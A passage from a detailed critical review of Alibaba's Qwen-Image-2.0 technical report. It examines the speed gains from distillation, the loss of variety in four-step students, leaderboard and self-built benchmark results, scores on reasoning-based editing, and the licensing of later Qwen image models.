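The saving is twentyfold if each of the 40 steps needed a second pass for CFG, and tenfold if not. *Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the team's follow-up in June, supports the larger figure, listing both the base model and the RL model at 80 passes.

Distillation speeds up only the transformer, but users wait for the whole system. The team has published no timings for any part of it, so the timings below are invented.

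| Part | 40 guided steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt enhancer | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Condition encoder | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Transformer, at 0.1 s per pass | 8.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Decoder | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 10.4 s | 2.8 s |

With these numbers, the transformer becomes 20 times faster and the user's wait becomes 3.7 times shorter. The enhancer now takes most of the time. With rewriting off, the totals are 8.4 and 0.8 seconds, and the wait becomes 10.5 times shorter. In general, if the other parts take $F$ seconds and each pass takes $p$ seconds, the speed-up is

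$$\frac{F + 80p}{F + 4p}$$

which approaches 20 only when $F$ is very small.

Measured speedups are also smaller than the reduction in passes. Yin and colleagues cut the number of passes a hundredfold for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the time per image fell about 29-fold, from 2.59 seconds to 0.09. The saving in computation still matters to a company that serves millions of images, even if each user notices less of it.

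### Scores for a later student

Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained new four-pass students from Qwen-Image-2.0 and reported the scores that the May report lacks. Their final model, Qwen-Image-Flash, may differ considerably from Qwen-Image-2.0-Distillation, but it uses the same method on the same base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5 rated pictures from 1 to 5 across 1,800 prompts. Each cell gives Gemini's average first.

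| Model | Passes | Landscapes | Portraits | Text-heavy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 3.52 / 4.24 | 3.64 / 4.30 | 3.08 / 3.73 |
| RL | 80 | 3.98 / 4.34 | 3.82 / 4.47 | 3.41 / 3.88 |
| Qwen-Image-Flash | 4 | 3.95 / 4.34 | 3.85 / 4.37 | 3.14 / 3.76 |

This is an impressive result for a twentieth of the passes. The student beats the base model in every column and nearly equals the RL model on landscapes. It falls furthest behind the RL model on text, where both judges score it much closer to the base model. The team acknowledges "minor text-rendering artifacts and residual noise". General ratings like these don't measure how many characters were wrong, and the team did not count them. The Turbo version of the later Qwen-Image-2.1 uses eight steps.

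Text quality fell more in editing. On requests to change the text in a picture, GPT 5.5 gave the multi-step teacher 3.69 and the final student 3.13, while Gemini gave them 3.25 and 3.18. Another student, trained on fewer editing examples, scored 3.58 and 3.35 respectively. The team preferred the version trained on more editing examples because it had the best overall average, helped by a large gain in style transfer.

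On Qwen-Image-Bench, the student scored 56.18, compared with 55.23 for the base model and 57.84 for the RL model, so it kept about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The share ranged from nearly three quarters for prompt following to 15 per cent for creative generation, where reinforcement learning had helped most.

These experiments also bear on May's confusion over the teacher. When Wu, Zhou and colleagues used the RL model as the only teacher, the student improved at first, but then its images developed distorted structures and matched the prompt less closely. They suggest that reinforcement learning gives the teacher a distribution that is harder for a four-step student to approximate. To fix this, they used the base model alone for the first three steps and an equal mixture of both teachers for the last.

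They also trained a student with the base model as its only teacher, the setup the May report describes. Its average score was 3.42 from Gemini and 4.15 from GPT 5.5, about the same as the base model's (3.41 and 4.09) and below the RL model's (3.74 and 4.26). If the May student did learn only from the base model, the claim that it is comparable to the RL model is probably overstated.

The choice of training prompts had a surprisingly large effect. The team generated 20,000 prompts each for landscapes, portraits and text-heavy pictures. A student trained only on the text-heavy prompts got the lowest text score from Gemini, 1.97, compared with 3.12 for one trained only on portraits and 2.05 for one trained on all three kinds. The team doesn't explain the result, but it trained the final model's generation side on portraits alone. In the May report, the team doesn't specify which prompts it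 used for its student, so the same mistake could have gone unnoticed there.

Other work suggests that fine detail is a general weakness of the method. In *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Alibaba, compare their own method with DMD2 on another image model. They report that DMD2 with four passes smooths textures and loses detail, but a picture comparison chosen by a rival method's developers is limited evidence.

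### Less variety

A student can produce excellent pictures that are nearly the same for a given prompt. Wu, Li and colleagues measured this by making nine pictures from each prompt, converting them into features with the vision model DINOv3, and subtracting their average similarity from 1, so a higher score means more variety. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.240 with 60 passes, while a four-pass DMD student of that model scored 0.137. The student's visual quality was almost unchanged and its score on an automatic measure of human preference rose, so an evaluation that looked at one picture per prompt would have missed the loss of variety.

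Much of the variety is lost in the first step, which settles the composition. Wu, Li and colleagues trained that step to follow the teacher's path and used DMD only for the other three, which raised the variety score to 0.179. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, tested the idea more directly on a student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. When they used the teacher for the stretch covered by the first step and left the student's other three steps unchanged, variety rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's own 0.269. They then reached 0.294 by training only 72,192 extra parameters for the first step. Two automatic preference scores fell by 0.7 and 1.5 per cent.

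The Qwen team could easily add such a correction. Tianhe Wu was a lead author of both the February method and the June follow-up, which mentions combining the two approaches as future work. Neither Qwen report measures how varied its student's pictures are.

Wang and colleagues did measure a few-step student of the first Qwen-Image, called Qwen-Image-Lightning, along with four students of other models. They made 256 pictures per prompt and calculated how likely a user would be to get at least one correct picture from $k$ attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance is

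$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

averaged over the prompts. On three of the four benchmarks they used the best score among $k$ pictures instead, which works similarly. All five students beat their teachers when $k$ was 1. With more attempts, the teachers overtook four of the five students on every benchmark. The exception was a student trained to follow its teacher's path.

Which model scores higher can depend on the number of attempts per prompt. Suppose the teacher succeeds 50 per cent of the time on one prompt and 10 per cent on another, while the student succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the first and never on the second. With one attempt per prompt, the average success rate is 45 per cent for the student and 30 per cent for the teacher. With eight attempts, the average chance of at least one success is 78 per cent for the teacher and 50 per cent for the student, because more attempts don't help the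 student with the second prompt.

To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues trained several four-step students from the same teacher, FLUX.1-dev. The MeanFlow student kept producing varied pictures throughout training and ended up scoring higher than the teacher on a test of following complex prompts, even when the comparison used the best of 64 pictures. The DMD2 student improved early and then declined, and its pictures became more alike. The decline was worse with stronger guidance but also happened with weak guidance. The MeanFlow result contradicts the view that path-following methods can't cope with so few steps. However, Wang and colleagues trained at 512 by 512 pixels and tested objects and their arrangement, so their results don't show which method is better for a 2K slide full of text.

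The comparison also gives teacher and student the same number of pictures, which favours the teacher if computation is limited. Qwen-Image-2.0 needs 80 passes to make one guided picture, and a four-pass student can make 20 pictures in the same number of passes. Someone who wants a good picture of a common subject will usually do better with the student. In the invented example, though, the teacher's three pictures per prompt would still beat the student's 60, by 57 per cent to 50, because the student never draws the second prompt correctly.

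## How the images compare with those of other models

On 22 April 2026, Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro ranked ninth on LMArena's text-to-image leaderboard, with a rating of 1168. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* cites this result and adds that no Chinese model ranked higher. The Decoder reproduced the leaderboard, including the ratings of the top four models. The last column below applies the Elo formula to each model's lead over Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro.

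| Rank | Model | Rating | Predicted share of votes against Qwen's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1507 | 88% |
| 2 | Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 1271 | 64% |
| 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 1242 | 60% |
| 4 | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 1232 | 59% |
| 9 | Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 1168 | |

The team writes that its model "reaches the top tier", which is fair if the tier means the group behind the leader. The leader, GPT-Image-2, is 236 points ahead of second place, and Qwen's model should win only about one vote in eight against it. Only 103 points separate second place from ninth, and Qwen's model should win more than a third of the votes against the second-place model. The team also writes that its model outperforms Nano Banana. It must mean Google's original model of that name, because both successors rank higher than Qwen's.

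The rating is based on 5,122 votes. Even if every vote had compared Qwen's model with an equal opponent, chance could move the rating by about 10 points either way. That could change the model's place among its neighbours but would not close the gap to the leaders. The ranking also became outdated quickly. In October, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-Image-2.5 and Qwen-Image-3.0 in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, and neither of these is among the April leaders.

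A company called Arena AI runs LMArena, but one caption in The Decoder calls LMArena an internal Alibaba benchmark, apparently confusing it with Alibaba's AI Arena. The runner-up on the leaderboard is Nano Banana 2, listed under its technical name, gemini-3.1-flash-image-preview, but The Decoder names Nano Banana Pro instead.

### Gains over earlier Qwen models

The evidence for the abstract's claim of substantial improvement in both generation and editing is a bar chart of LMArena ratings. Qwen-Image-2.0 is rated higher than both Qwen-Image-2512 and the first Qwen-Image overall and in all seven categories: product images, 3D modelling, cartoons, photorealism, art, portraits and text rendering.

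The new model's largest lead over its predecessor is in portraits, where it has 1213 Elo points to the older model's 1155, according to The Decoder. With a lead of that size, it would be expected to win about 58 per cent of votes between the two. Its leads in the other categories are smaller. The improvement is consistent, but calling it "substantial" somewhat overstates it.

Text rendering gained less than portraits, which is surprising because long text comes first on the team's list of problems to solve. This may be because few arena visitors ask for a full slide or a page of calligraphy. If most want a shop sign or a short title, the older model may already be able to produce it, and the votes would not reflect the new model's main advantage.

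The chart has no editing category, so it supports only half of the claim. The editing ratings the team published in June compare the model before and after preference tuning, and don't include the older Qwen-Image-Edit models.

### Examples the team chose

The May report compares models on editing and long text mainly through example images. The team gave several models the same requests, put the results side by side and described what each model got wrong. The table lists the faults the team described in four rival models, including Seedream 5.0 Lite from ByteDance and Wan2.7 Pro from another team at Alibaba. The first four requests are for new images, and the rest are edits.

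| Request | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 5.0 Lite | Wan2.7 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid Pavilion text | Tiny characters, many errors | Repeated passages, typos | Small, inaccurate characters | Unrelated text |
| Street with two shops | Illegible small posters | Incoherent text on a poster | Wrong characters on banners | Rider's slogan set like a subtitle |
| Couple in a pub | Stone wall too smooth | Sign looks pasted on | "DAILY" missing, "12-8M" | "SERVE(D)" with brackets |
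| Couple on a platform | None named | Invented "1680" on the train | Skin and hair too smooth, one digit too sharp | Chinese text on the train |
| Waterfall poem | Not discussed | Characters too small | One wrong character | Poem written twice |
| 40-character poem | Not discussed | Couplets in the wrong order | Broken columns | None named |
| Cat and hat | Not discussed | Unrealistic objects | Carrot and tissue behind the cat | Cat's posture changed |
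| Painter in Switzerland | Not discussed | Different face and posture | Easel misplaced | Painter's ethnicity changed, sitter unlike the photo |

The first prompt is the hardest test of text rendering. It asks for a Chinese scroll painting of a scholar beside a stream, with the complete 324-character preface that Wang Xizhi wrote at the Orchid Pavilion in the year 353. The text must be in Wang's small regular script, in columns that run from right to left. The team writes that only Qwen-Image-2.0 succeeded, "with negligible errors", which suggests that even the image the team chose has some errors.

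In the street scene, which Alibaba Cloud also uses as a demonstration, Wan2.7 Pro drew the shop signs correctly but printed the delivery rider's slogan in a corner instead of on the rider's back. The two poem requests test placement as well as spelling, because a poem on a traditional Chinese landscape belongs in the empty part of the sky. According to the team, Qwen-Image-2.0 wrote both poems vertically and in the right order. In the request with the cat, it added the hat, carrot and tissue without changing the cat, while the older Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 changed the cat's fur.

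These pictures do show that the model can do such things. A correct scroll with 324 characters is impressive even if it took several attempts, because a model that couldn't render text reliably would not produce one by luck. Most of the errors in the rivals' pictures are real too, and any reader of Chinese can check for a missing word or a duplicated poem.

Some of the judgments are matters of taste, however, and most of these concern the two strongest rivals. The team criticizes GPT-Image-2's pub scene for a wall that looks too smooth. It faults Nano Banana Pro for lettering that is too small in one edit and for unrealistic objects in another. It doesn't discuss any edits by GPT-Image-2.

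The portrait examples are also an odd test of portraits, because nearly all the faults the team names concern signs, numbers and the train. Only the remark about Seedream's smooth skin and hair concerns the people. Both prompts read like captions for existing photographs, and the pub prompt even mentions the coasters under the glasses. Qwen-Image-2.0 was trained on detailed captions like these, which may give it an advantage that it would not have with an ordinary user's request.

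### Why the examples give no success rate

A model that draws each character correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would produce a flawless copy of the Orchid Pavilion preface in only 4 per cent of attempts. A model with 99.9 per cent accuracy per character would do so in 72 per cent. A designer would find the first model almost useless for this job and the second quite dependable, but one good picture could have come from either.

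The team does not say how many prompts it tried or how many pictures it made for each. If a model succeeds once in five attempts on average, ten attempts give it an 89 per cent chance of at least one good picture. The team also does not say whether the prompt enhancer rewrote the prompts for Qwen-Image-2.0.

The arena votes also suggest that the examples are not typical. The team prefers its own model to GPT-Image-2 in all four generation examples. At the arena's predicted odds, Qwen's model would win four random comparisons in a row about once in 4,000 tries. It may well be stronger on long Chinese text than on the arena's usual requests, which would make four straight wins much more likely. But the team had an incentive to choose prompts that suited its model. The street prompt is an advertisement for Qwen-Image-2.0, with its name and selling points written on the shops, the snowman's blackboard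 and the rider.

For two of the headline abilities, slides and text in many languages, the team shows only its own model's images and makes no comparison of any kind with other models.

The new report has no table of the finished model's scores on standard automated tests. Such a table would have helped, and the team published several of these scores for the first Qwen-Image, including some for long and Chinese text. *Qwen-Image-Bench* reasonably points out that the best models now score so close to the maximum on the older tests that the results barely separate them. Counting wrong characters would still separate them, as the rivals' failures on the Orchid Pavilion text show. The team built a test of this kind for its compressor and could have run the same text-reading software on a few hundred generated posters.

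### Qwen-Image-Bench

The Qwen team published its own benchmark in May 2026, the same month as the report on the model. It has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in both Chinese and English. The language models Qwen3-Max and ChatGPT-5.2 drafted the prompts, and professional artists rewrote or discarded the weak ones.

The judge is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that the team trained on more than 130,000 pictures scored by people. The team recruited 80 annotators with art-school degrees in photography, directing or fine arts. At least three annotators scored each picture, without knowing which model had made it.

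The scoring program averages the judge's marks for single details, or "facets", within each of 23 abilities. It then averages the abilities within each of five areas, and finally the areas themselves. A facet therefore counts for more when its ability has fewer facets. For example, if an area had two abilities, one with a single facet scoring 100 and the other with three facets scoring 60, 60 and 0, the abilities would average 100 and 40. The area would score 70, although the plain average of the four facets is 55.

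Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro ranked fifth among 18 models for prompts in either language. The table compares the judge's scores for Chinese prompts with ratings from senior human experts, who gave each picture an overall mark from 1 to 10 in each area.

| Model | Judge's score (0 to 100) | Human rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 64.69 | 9.10 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 59.82 | 8.71 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 59.65 | 7.43 |
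| Nano Banana Pro | 59.45 | 8.63 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 57.84 | 6.99 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 57.22 | 6.44 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | 52.06 | 5.45 |
| First Qwen Image | 49.23 | 2.70 |

The top four models are the same as on LMArena. Qwen's model ranks fifth here rather than ninth partly because the benchmark includes no models from Microsoft AI, Reve or xAI, which all had models ahead of it on LMArena.

The gap between Qwen's model and Google's models also looks much larger in the human ratings. Qwen's model trails Nano Banana Pro by 1.6 points in both the judge's scores and the experts' ratings, but the judge's scale goes up to 100, while the experts' runs from 1 to 10.

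### The conflict of interest and the agreement with experts

The developers are evaluating their own model. *Qwen-Image-Bench* has 38 authors, 30 of whom also contributed to Qwen-Image-2.0. The benchmark team chose the abilities to test, recruited the annotators and built the judge from a Qwen model. They also recommend using the benchmark to guide improvements to image models. If the Qwen developers do this, their later models will have been trained to do well on the test.

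The team's answer to such doubts is a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's ranking and the experts'. This is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. The published scores reproduce the figure. Across the 18 models the squared differences add up to 74, which gives 1 − 444/5814 = 0.92. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.

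The individual ranks give some evidence that the judge does not favour Qwen's models. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro is fifth in both lists. The judge ranks Qwen-Image-2512 four places lower than the experts do, and two rival models from the FLUX.2 family four places higher. A judge with a strong bias towards Qwen would probably have made the opposite errors. The experts' ratings are not independent evidence, though, because the Qwen team collected them as well.

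A correlation of 0.92 is also easier to reach than it sounds when the models differ as much as these do. A judge that swapped every neighbouring pair in the ranking, first with second, third with fourth and so on, would still reach 0.98. The correlation shows that the judge can tell strong models from weak ones, but it cannot confirm a lead as small as the 0.62 points between Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro and Seedream 5.0, although the human experts agree with that order.

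Averages over 1,000 prompts can also hide many scoring errors on individual pictures. In the team's October study of prompt rewriting, a judge that scored pictures one at a time agreed with people barely more often than chance.

### Strengths and weaknesses on the benchmark

The detailed scores match the team's examples better than the arena votes do. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro scores 11.4 points above the average of Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro on text accuracy. It leads the same group by 10.2 points on storyboards and 5.3 on comics, but falls behind on human anatomy, game design and the appearance of objects.

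Elsewhere in the paper, the team lists text accuracy and comics among the model's weak points. Both statements can be true if the model is worse at text than at visual style but still better at text than most rivals. In creative generation, the model's ten best facets average 76.5 and its five worst average 55.5.

Qwen-Image-2.0 scored 14.75 points higher than Qwen-Image-2512 in creative generation, which includes text rendering and design, but only 2.63 points higher in basic image quality. If casual voters mostly notice image quality, this helps explain the modest lead on LMArena. Some of the gain may come from the prompt enhancer, whose setting the team does not state.

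No model did well at everything. The highest score for anatomy was 20.9. Since a pass earns 60 points and a fail earns none, even the model with that score must have failed in at least 65 per cent of the pictures judged on anatomy. The highest score for physical logic, such as whether objects obey gravity, was 31.9.

### A rival team at Alibaba

The Wan team also asked people to compare its model with others. For new images and general edits, *Wan-Image* defines a win score:

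$$\text{win score} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{both good}}{\text{total}}$$

Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons and loses 20, and the voters call both pictures good in 30 and neither good in 10. Its score is (40 + 30/2)/100 = 55 per cent, and its opponent's is 35 per cent. The two scores can add up to less than 100 per cent because neither model gets credit when both pictures are bad.

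The Wan team reports that, by this measure, its model beat Seedream 5.0 Lite and GPT Image 1.5, and that it trailed Nano Banana Pro overall but matched it on text rendering and photorealism. The team compares its model with Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro only in selected pictures, so the evaluation gives no usable score for Qwen.

In the Qwen team's examples, the Wan model leaves out the Orchid Pavilion text completely and writes a poem twice, but in the Wan team's evaluation, the same family of models is as good at text as Nano Banana Pro. Both accounts may be accurate, since the prompts were different, so it is better not to generalise from either set.

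The other claim is that Qwen has the best Chinese model. On LMArena, GPT Image 1.5 was 74 points ahead of Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro. If the Wan model beats GPT Image 1.5, it should also rank above Qwen's model. Either the two groups of voters had different preferences, or Wan's latest model was not yet on the leaderboard in April.

### Edits that require reasoning

The most informative outside test covers editing, for which the May report has no ratings. Yang and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built RISEBench++, a benchmark of 1,000 editing requests in English and Chinese. The model has to work out what should change, because the requests don't describe the finished picture. It may have to show a scene at a later time, predict the result of an action, correct the reading on an instrument or solve a puzzle in the picture.

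Gemini models score each edit from 1 to 5 on whether it follows from correct reasoning, whether everything else stayed the same, and whether the changed area looks right. An edit counts as solved only if it gets 5 on all three. The table shows the percentage of English requests that each system solved, for some of the 58 systems tested. "Several turns" means sequences of three to five linked edits.

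| Model | Overall | Several turns | Counterfactual | Logic | Space | Cause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 56.6 | 39.0 | 72.0 | 27.0 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 67.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 54.6 | 38.0 | 65.0 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 71.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 44.9 | 34.0 | 49.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| First Nano Banana | 36.8 | 11.0 | 47.0 | 11.0 | 39.5 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
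| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 6.5 | 36.0 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 22.0 |

Qwen-Image-2.0 solved 30.3 per cent of the English requests and 29.4 per cent of the Chinese ones. Its English score is nearly twice that of Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 1,000 requests. This result is the best independent support for the team's claim that editing improved substantially. The score on requests with more than one input picture also rose, from 19.2 to 32.1 per cent. The newer Qwen-Image-2.1 solved only 16.3 per cent of all the English requests.

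The model did much worse against its competitors than it had on LMArena. It came sixteenth of the 19 closed models, below the first Nano Banana, which the team says it beats at generation. It also finished behind two other Chinese models, HunyuanImage-3.5 with 34.8 per cent and Wan2.7-Image-Pro with 33.5. The Wan score is probably too low, because Wan solved none of the English requests with several input pictures but 32.1 per cent of the same requests in Chinese, which looks like a technical fault.

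Sequences of edits were Qwen-Image-2.0's worst category, with none solved in English and 1 per cent in Chinese. Errors accumulate over several turns, so if each of four edits succeeded 30 per cent of the time, all four would succeed in less than 1 per cent of cases. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, but it solved 39 per cent, so the best models must be doing something better than repeating single edits. Qwen-Image-3.0 solved 34 per cent, which suggests that the Qwen team has since fixed much of the problem.

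A picture with one small flaw counts as a failure, so these percentages are not the share of edits that a user would accept. The strict rule also makes the results sensitive to mistakes by the judges. When Yang and colleagues had four people mark 200 edits, the correlation between the human marks and the judge's was 0.84 for reasoning, but only 0.61 for preserving the rest of the picture and 0.41 for visual plausibility. Judges from Google might also prefer pictures from Google's models, although an OpenAI model came first.

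Reasoning accounts for much of the difficulty, and image quality for less. Yang and colleagues found that a small open model, FLUX.2 Klein 9B, solved 12.9 per cent of the requests by itself. When they had the language model GPT-5.1 first work out what the finished picture should look like, it solved 40.5 per cent, well above Qwen-Image-2.0's score. In Qwen's system, the prompt enhancer would do that planning.

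## What Alibaba has released and what outsiders can check

Qwen released the weights and technical report for its first image model on the same day, 4 August 2025, according to the model card. The Apache 2.0 licence let anyone build a product on the model.

Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.0 in February 2026 as a free demo and an invitation-only cloud service. The first model's weights had come out on launch day, though The Decoder wrote at the time of the 2.0 release that they had come out about a month later. It also wrote that most users on a Reddit forum for running models at home expected the new model's weights to follow the same schedule. In August, Hugging Face's page for the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* still listed no downloadable model, and in October, Yang and colleagues counted Qwen-Image-2.0 among the closed models in their editing test.

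| Model | Launch | How people can use it | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Download | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | February 2026 | Alibaba's services | No public weights |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | July 2026 | Alibaba's services | No public weights |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | Download | Non-commercial |
| Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo | October 2026 | Download or hosted service | Non-commercial |

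Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-3.0 on 21 July, before Qwen-Image-2.1, with a blog post but no technical report or weights. Cheng Qian tested it that day for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, in *Qwen-Image 3.0成全能打工仔！一键搞定专业图文物料，还能直出神图* (2026). The model accepts prompts of up to 4,500 tokens, more than four times Qwen-Image-2.0's limit. In Cheng's test, it wrote out a Tang-dynasty essay of nearly 800 characters with none wrong or missing. It also drew a 20-panel comic in one go, although it got the cat's scale wrong in one panel, making it small enough to curl up in a hand.

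These are single pictures from a journalist's first day with the model, so they don't show how often it succeeds. In November, *WeLM-Image* (2026), a paper on another developer's image model, still listed Qwen-Image-3.0 as proprietary. Outsiders can judge the pictures Qwen-Image-3.0 makes, but they know even less about how it works than about how Qwen-Image-2.0 works.

### Open weights with a narrower licence

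Qwen-Image-2.1 followed on 20 September, and its weights are on Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope. Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, argues that the licence matters more than any of the model's benchmark scores. The licence lets people use, copy, change and pass on the model "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY". A company that wants to use the model in a product must email Alibaba's Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory for a separate licence. Qwen lists the same research licence on its page for the Turbo version.

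TechNode calls Qwen-Image-2.1 open-source, but "open weights" is more accurate, because open-source licences, as usually defined, allow commercial use. The new terms change little for researchers. Cornelißen expects many businesses to stay with four earlier models that remain under Apache 2.0, including the first Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, even though they are weaker.

The May report gives no reason for keeping the weights of Qwen-Image-2.0 private. The obvious explanation is commercial, since Alibaba sells access to the model, and customers who could run it themselves would have less reason to pay. The terms for 2.1 fit this explanation, because paying users need Alibaba's permission while researchers can work freely.

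Alibaba's May report describes Qwen-Image-2.0 in detail, but the model's weights have not been released. On the report's Hugging Face page, one reader asked whether the model would ever be open. Another put the odds at 50/50 and pointed out that Qwen had published a report without weights for one language model, Qwen 3.5 Omni, and weights without a report for another, Qwen 3.5. Similarly, Qwen-Image-2.1 has weights, but Baidu's researchers had only its code repository to cite when they tested it.

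### How close Qwen-Image-2.1 is to 2.0

Qwen-Image-2.0 and 2.1 look closely related. Both generate and edit images with one set of weights, work at 2K, and use Qwen3-VL to read the prompt, and the figure of 7 billion parameters applies to both. Cornelißen reports from the model card that the transformer in 2.1 has 32 "single-stream" layers, in which text and image tokens share the same weights. This makes it more likely that text and image tokens also share weights in Qwen-Image-2.0, as the wording of the May report suggests.

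But 2.1 is a different model from Qwen-Image-2.0. It can produce transparent pictures, which need a fourth value for opacity at every pixel, so its compressor probably differs from the one in the May report. It accepts up to ten reference pictures, and users can mark the area to edit with a circle, a brush stroke or a separate mask. In the reasoning test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen-Image-2.0 solved almost twice as many English requests as 2.1. Scores for 2.1 therefore don't confirm or refute claims about 2.0.

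The weights are most useful for answering questions about the design. Anyone who downloads 2.1 can read its patch size from the configuration files and look for massive activations in its layers. They can pass images of small text through its encoder and decoder and count the characters that change. They can also give 2.1 and its faster Turbo version the same prompts and measure whether Turbo's pictures vary less.

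### Size, memory and speed

At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter transformer takes up 14 gigabytes, compared with 40 for the first Qwen-Image's transformer. Unsloth, which released a compressed copy of the transformer as *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, warns that users also need the compressor and the Qwen3-VL text encoder. If the encoder has 8 billion parameters, the size PixVerse gives for Qwen-Image-2.0's encoder, it adds another 16 gigabytes.

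Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that the model runs on an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of memory, although the total of 30 gigabytes would not fit on it. There are at least two ways around this limit. The text encoder has to run only once per request, so a program can remove it from the card's memory before loading the transformer. The weights can also be stored with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the transformer shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes. Unsloth measures which layers this rounding harms most and stores them more precisely. Rounding can still change the pictures, so people who test a compressed copy should compare it with the original before attributing a fault to the model.

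Martindale also gives a time of less than 30 seconds per picture, probably for pictures smaller than 2K, fewer than the default 40 steps, or both. A transformer needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If a 2K picture has 4,096 tokens, one pass takes about 57 trillion operations, and 40 passes take 2.3 quadrillion. NVIDIA rates the RTX 3090 at about 71 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Even at that speed, which real software does not reach, 40 passes would take about 32 seconds, and 80 passes with classifier-free guidance would take about 65.

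The Turbo version makes an image in eight steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). That is a fifth as many steps as the base model takes, and a tenth as many passes through the network if the base model uses guidance and the Turbo version does not. The two have the same architecture, so the reduction comes entirely from distillation. Outsiders can time both models and compare their pictures. They can't test the May report's claim that four steps look as good as 40, because Alibaba has not released either of the models in that comparison.

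### Tests of image quality and editing

Alibaba claimed at release that 2.1 beats Google's Nano Banana 2, but Martindale reports that the comparison used Alibaba's own benchmark. If that benchmark was Qwen-Image-Bench, 2.1 scores higher only when the prompt enhancer rewrites the prompts.

Outside evidence on editing comes from a competitor, Baidu's ERNIE team. *HiUni* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on two public benchmarks, ImgEdit and GEdit, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The table shows the ImgEdit scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, for Qwen-Image-2.1 and the older Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which has 20 billion parameters and only does editing.

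| Kind of edit | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | Qwen-Image-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add an object | 4.22 | 4.17 |
| Adjust an object | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Extract an object | 3.34 | 2.16 |
| Replace an object | 4.37 | 4.48 |
| Remove an object | 3.98 | 4.13 |
| Change the background | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| Change the style | 4.39 | 4.27 |
| Combine several edits | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| Change an action | 4.69 | 2.89 |
| Overall | 4.01 | 3.69 |

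The older model scores higher overall, but its lead comes entirely from two of the nine categories, extraction and actions. Without them, Qwen-Image-2.1 would average 4.03 and the older model 4.01. If having a third as many parameters had made 2.1 worse at editing in general, its scores should have fallen more evenly across the categories.

The low score for extraction could be a side effect of the model's support for transparency. If 2.1 returned an object on a transparent background and the testing software displayed that background as black, the judge might have marked the picture down. This is only a guess, but anyone with the weights can check it by looking at the image files the model produces. Transparency would not explain the larger drop for actions, where the model has to change what someone in the picture is doing.

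On GEdit, which scores edits from 0 to 10, Qwen-Image-2.1 also trails, scoring 6.92 to the other model's 7.17 for English requests and 6.73 to 7.19 for Chinese ones. The two models score almost the same on how good the pictures look, but Qwen-Image-2.1 scores lower on whether the edit matches the request. The gap is larger in Chinese, which is surprising for a Chinese model.

Baidu had some reason to want a low score for 2.1, because its own model is just behind on ImgEdit, at 3.66. It had no such reason to favour Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which beats Baidu's model by more. Yang and colleagues also found 2.1 slightly behind the older editor. Together, the two tests suggest that Alibaba fitted generation and most of the older model's editing ability into a much smaller transformer, but did not improve editing overall.

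*WeLM-Image* reports much higher scores for Qwen-Image-3.0 on the same two benchmarks, 4.60 on ImgEdit and 8.52 on GEdit. These scores can't be compared with Baidu's to measure progress, because scores on these benchmarks depend on the judge, and Baidu replaced GEdit's usual judge with GPT-5.2.

### What it would take to reproduce the May report

To reproduce Qwen-Image-2.0, another laboratory would have to build the same network, train it on similar data and obtain similar results. The May report gives much of the recipe, including the order of the data stages, the learning rates and the batch sizes, but it leaves out too much for anyone to follow the recipe exactly.

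| Part of the system | Missing from the report |
|---|---|
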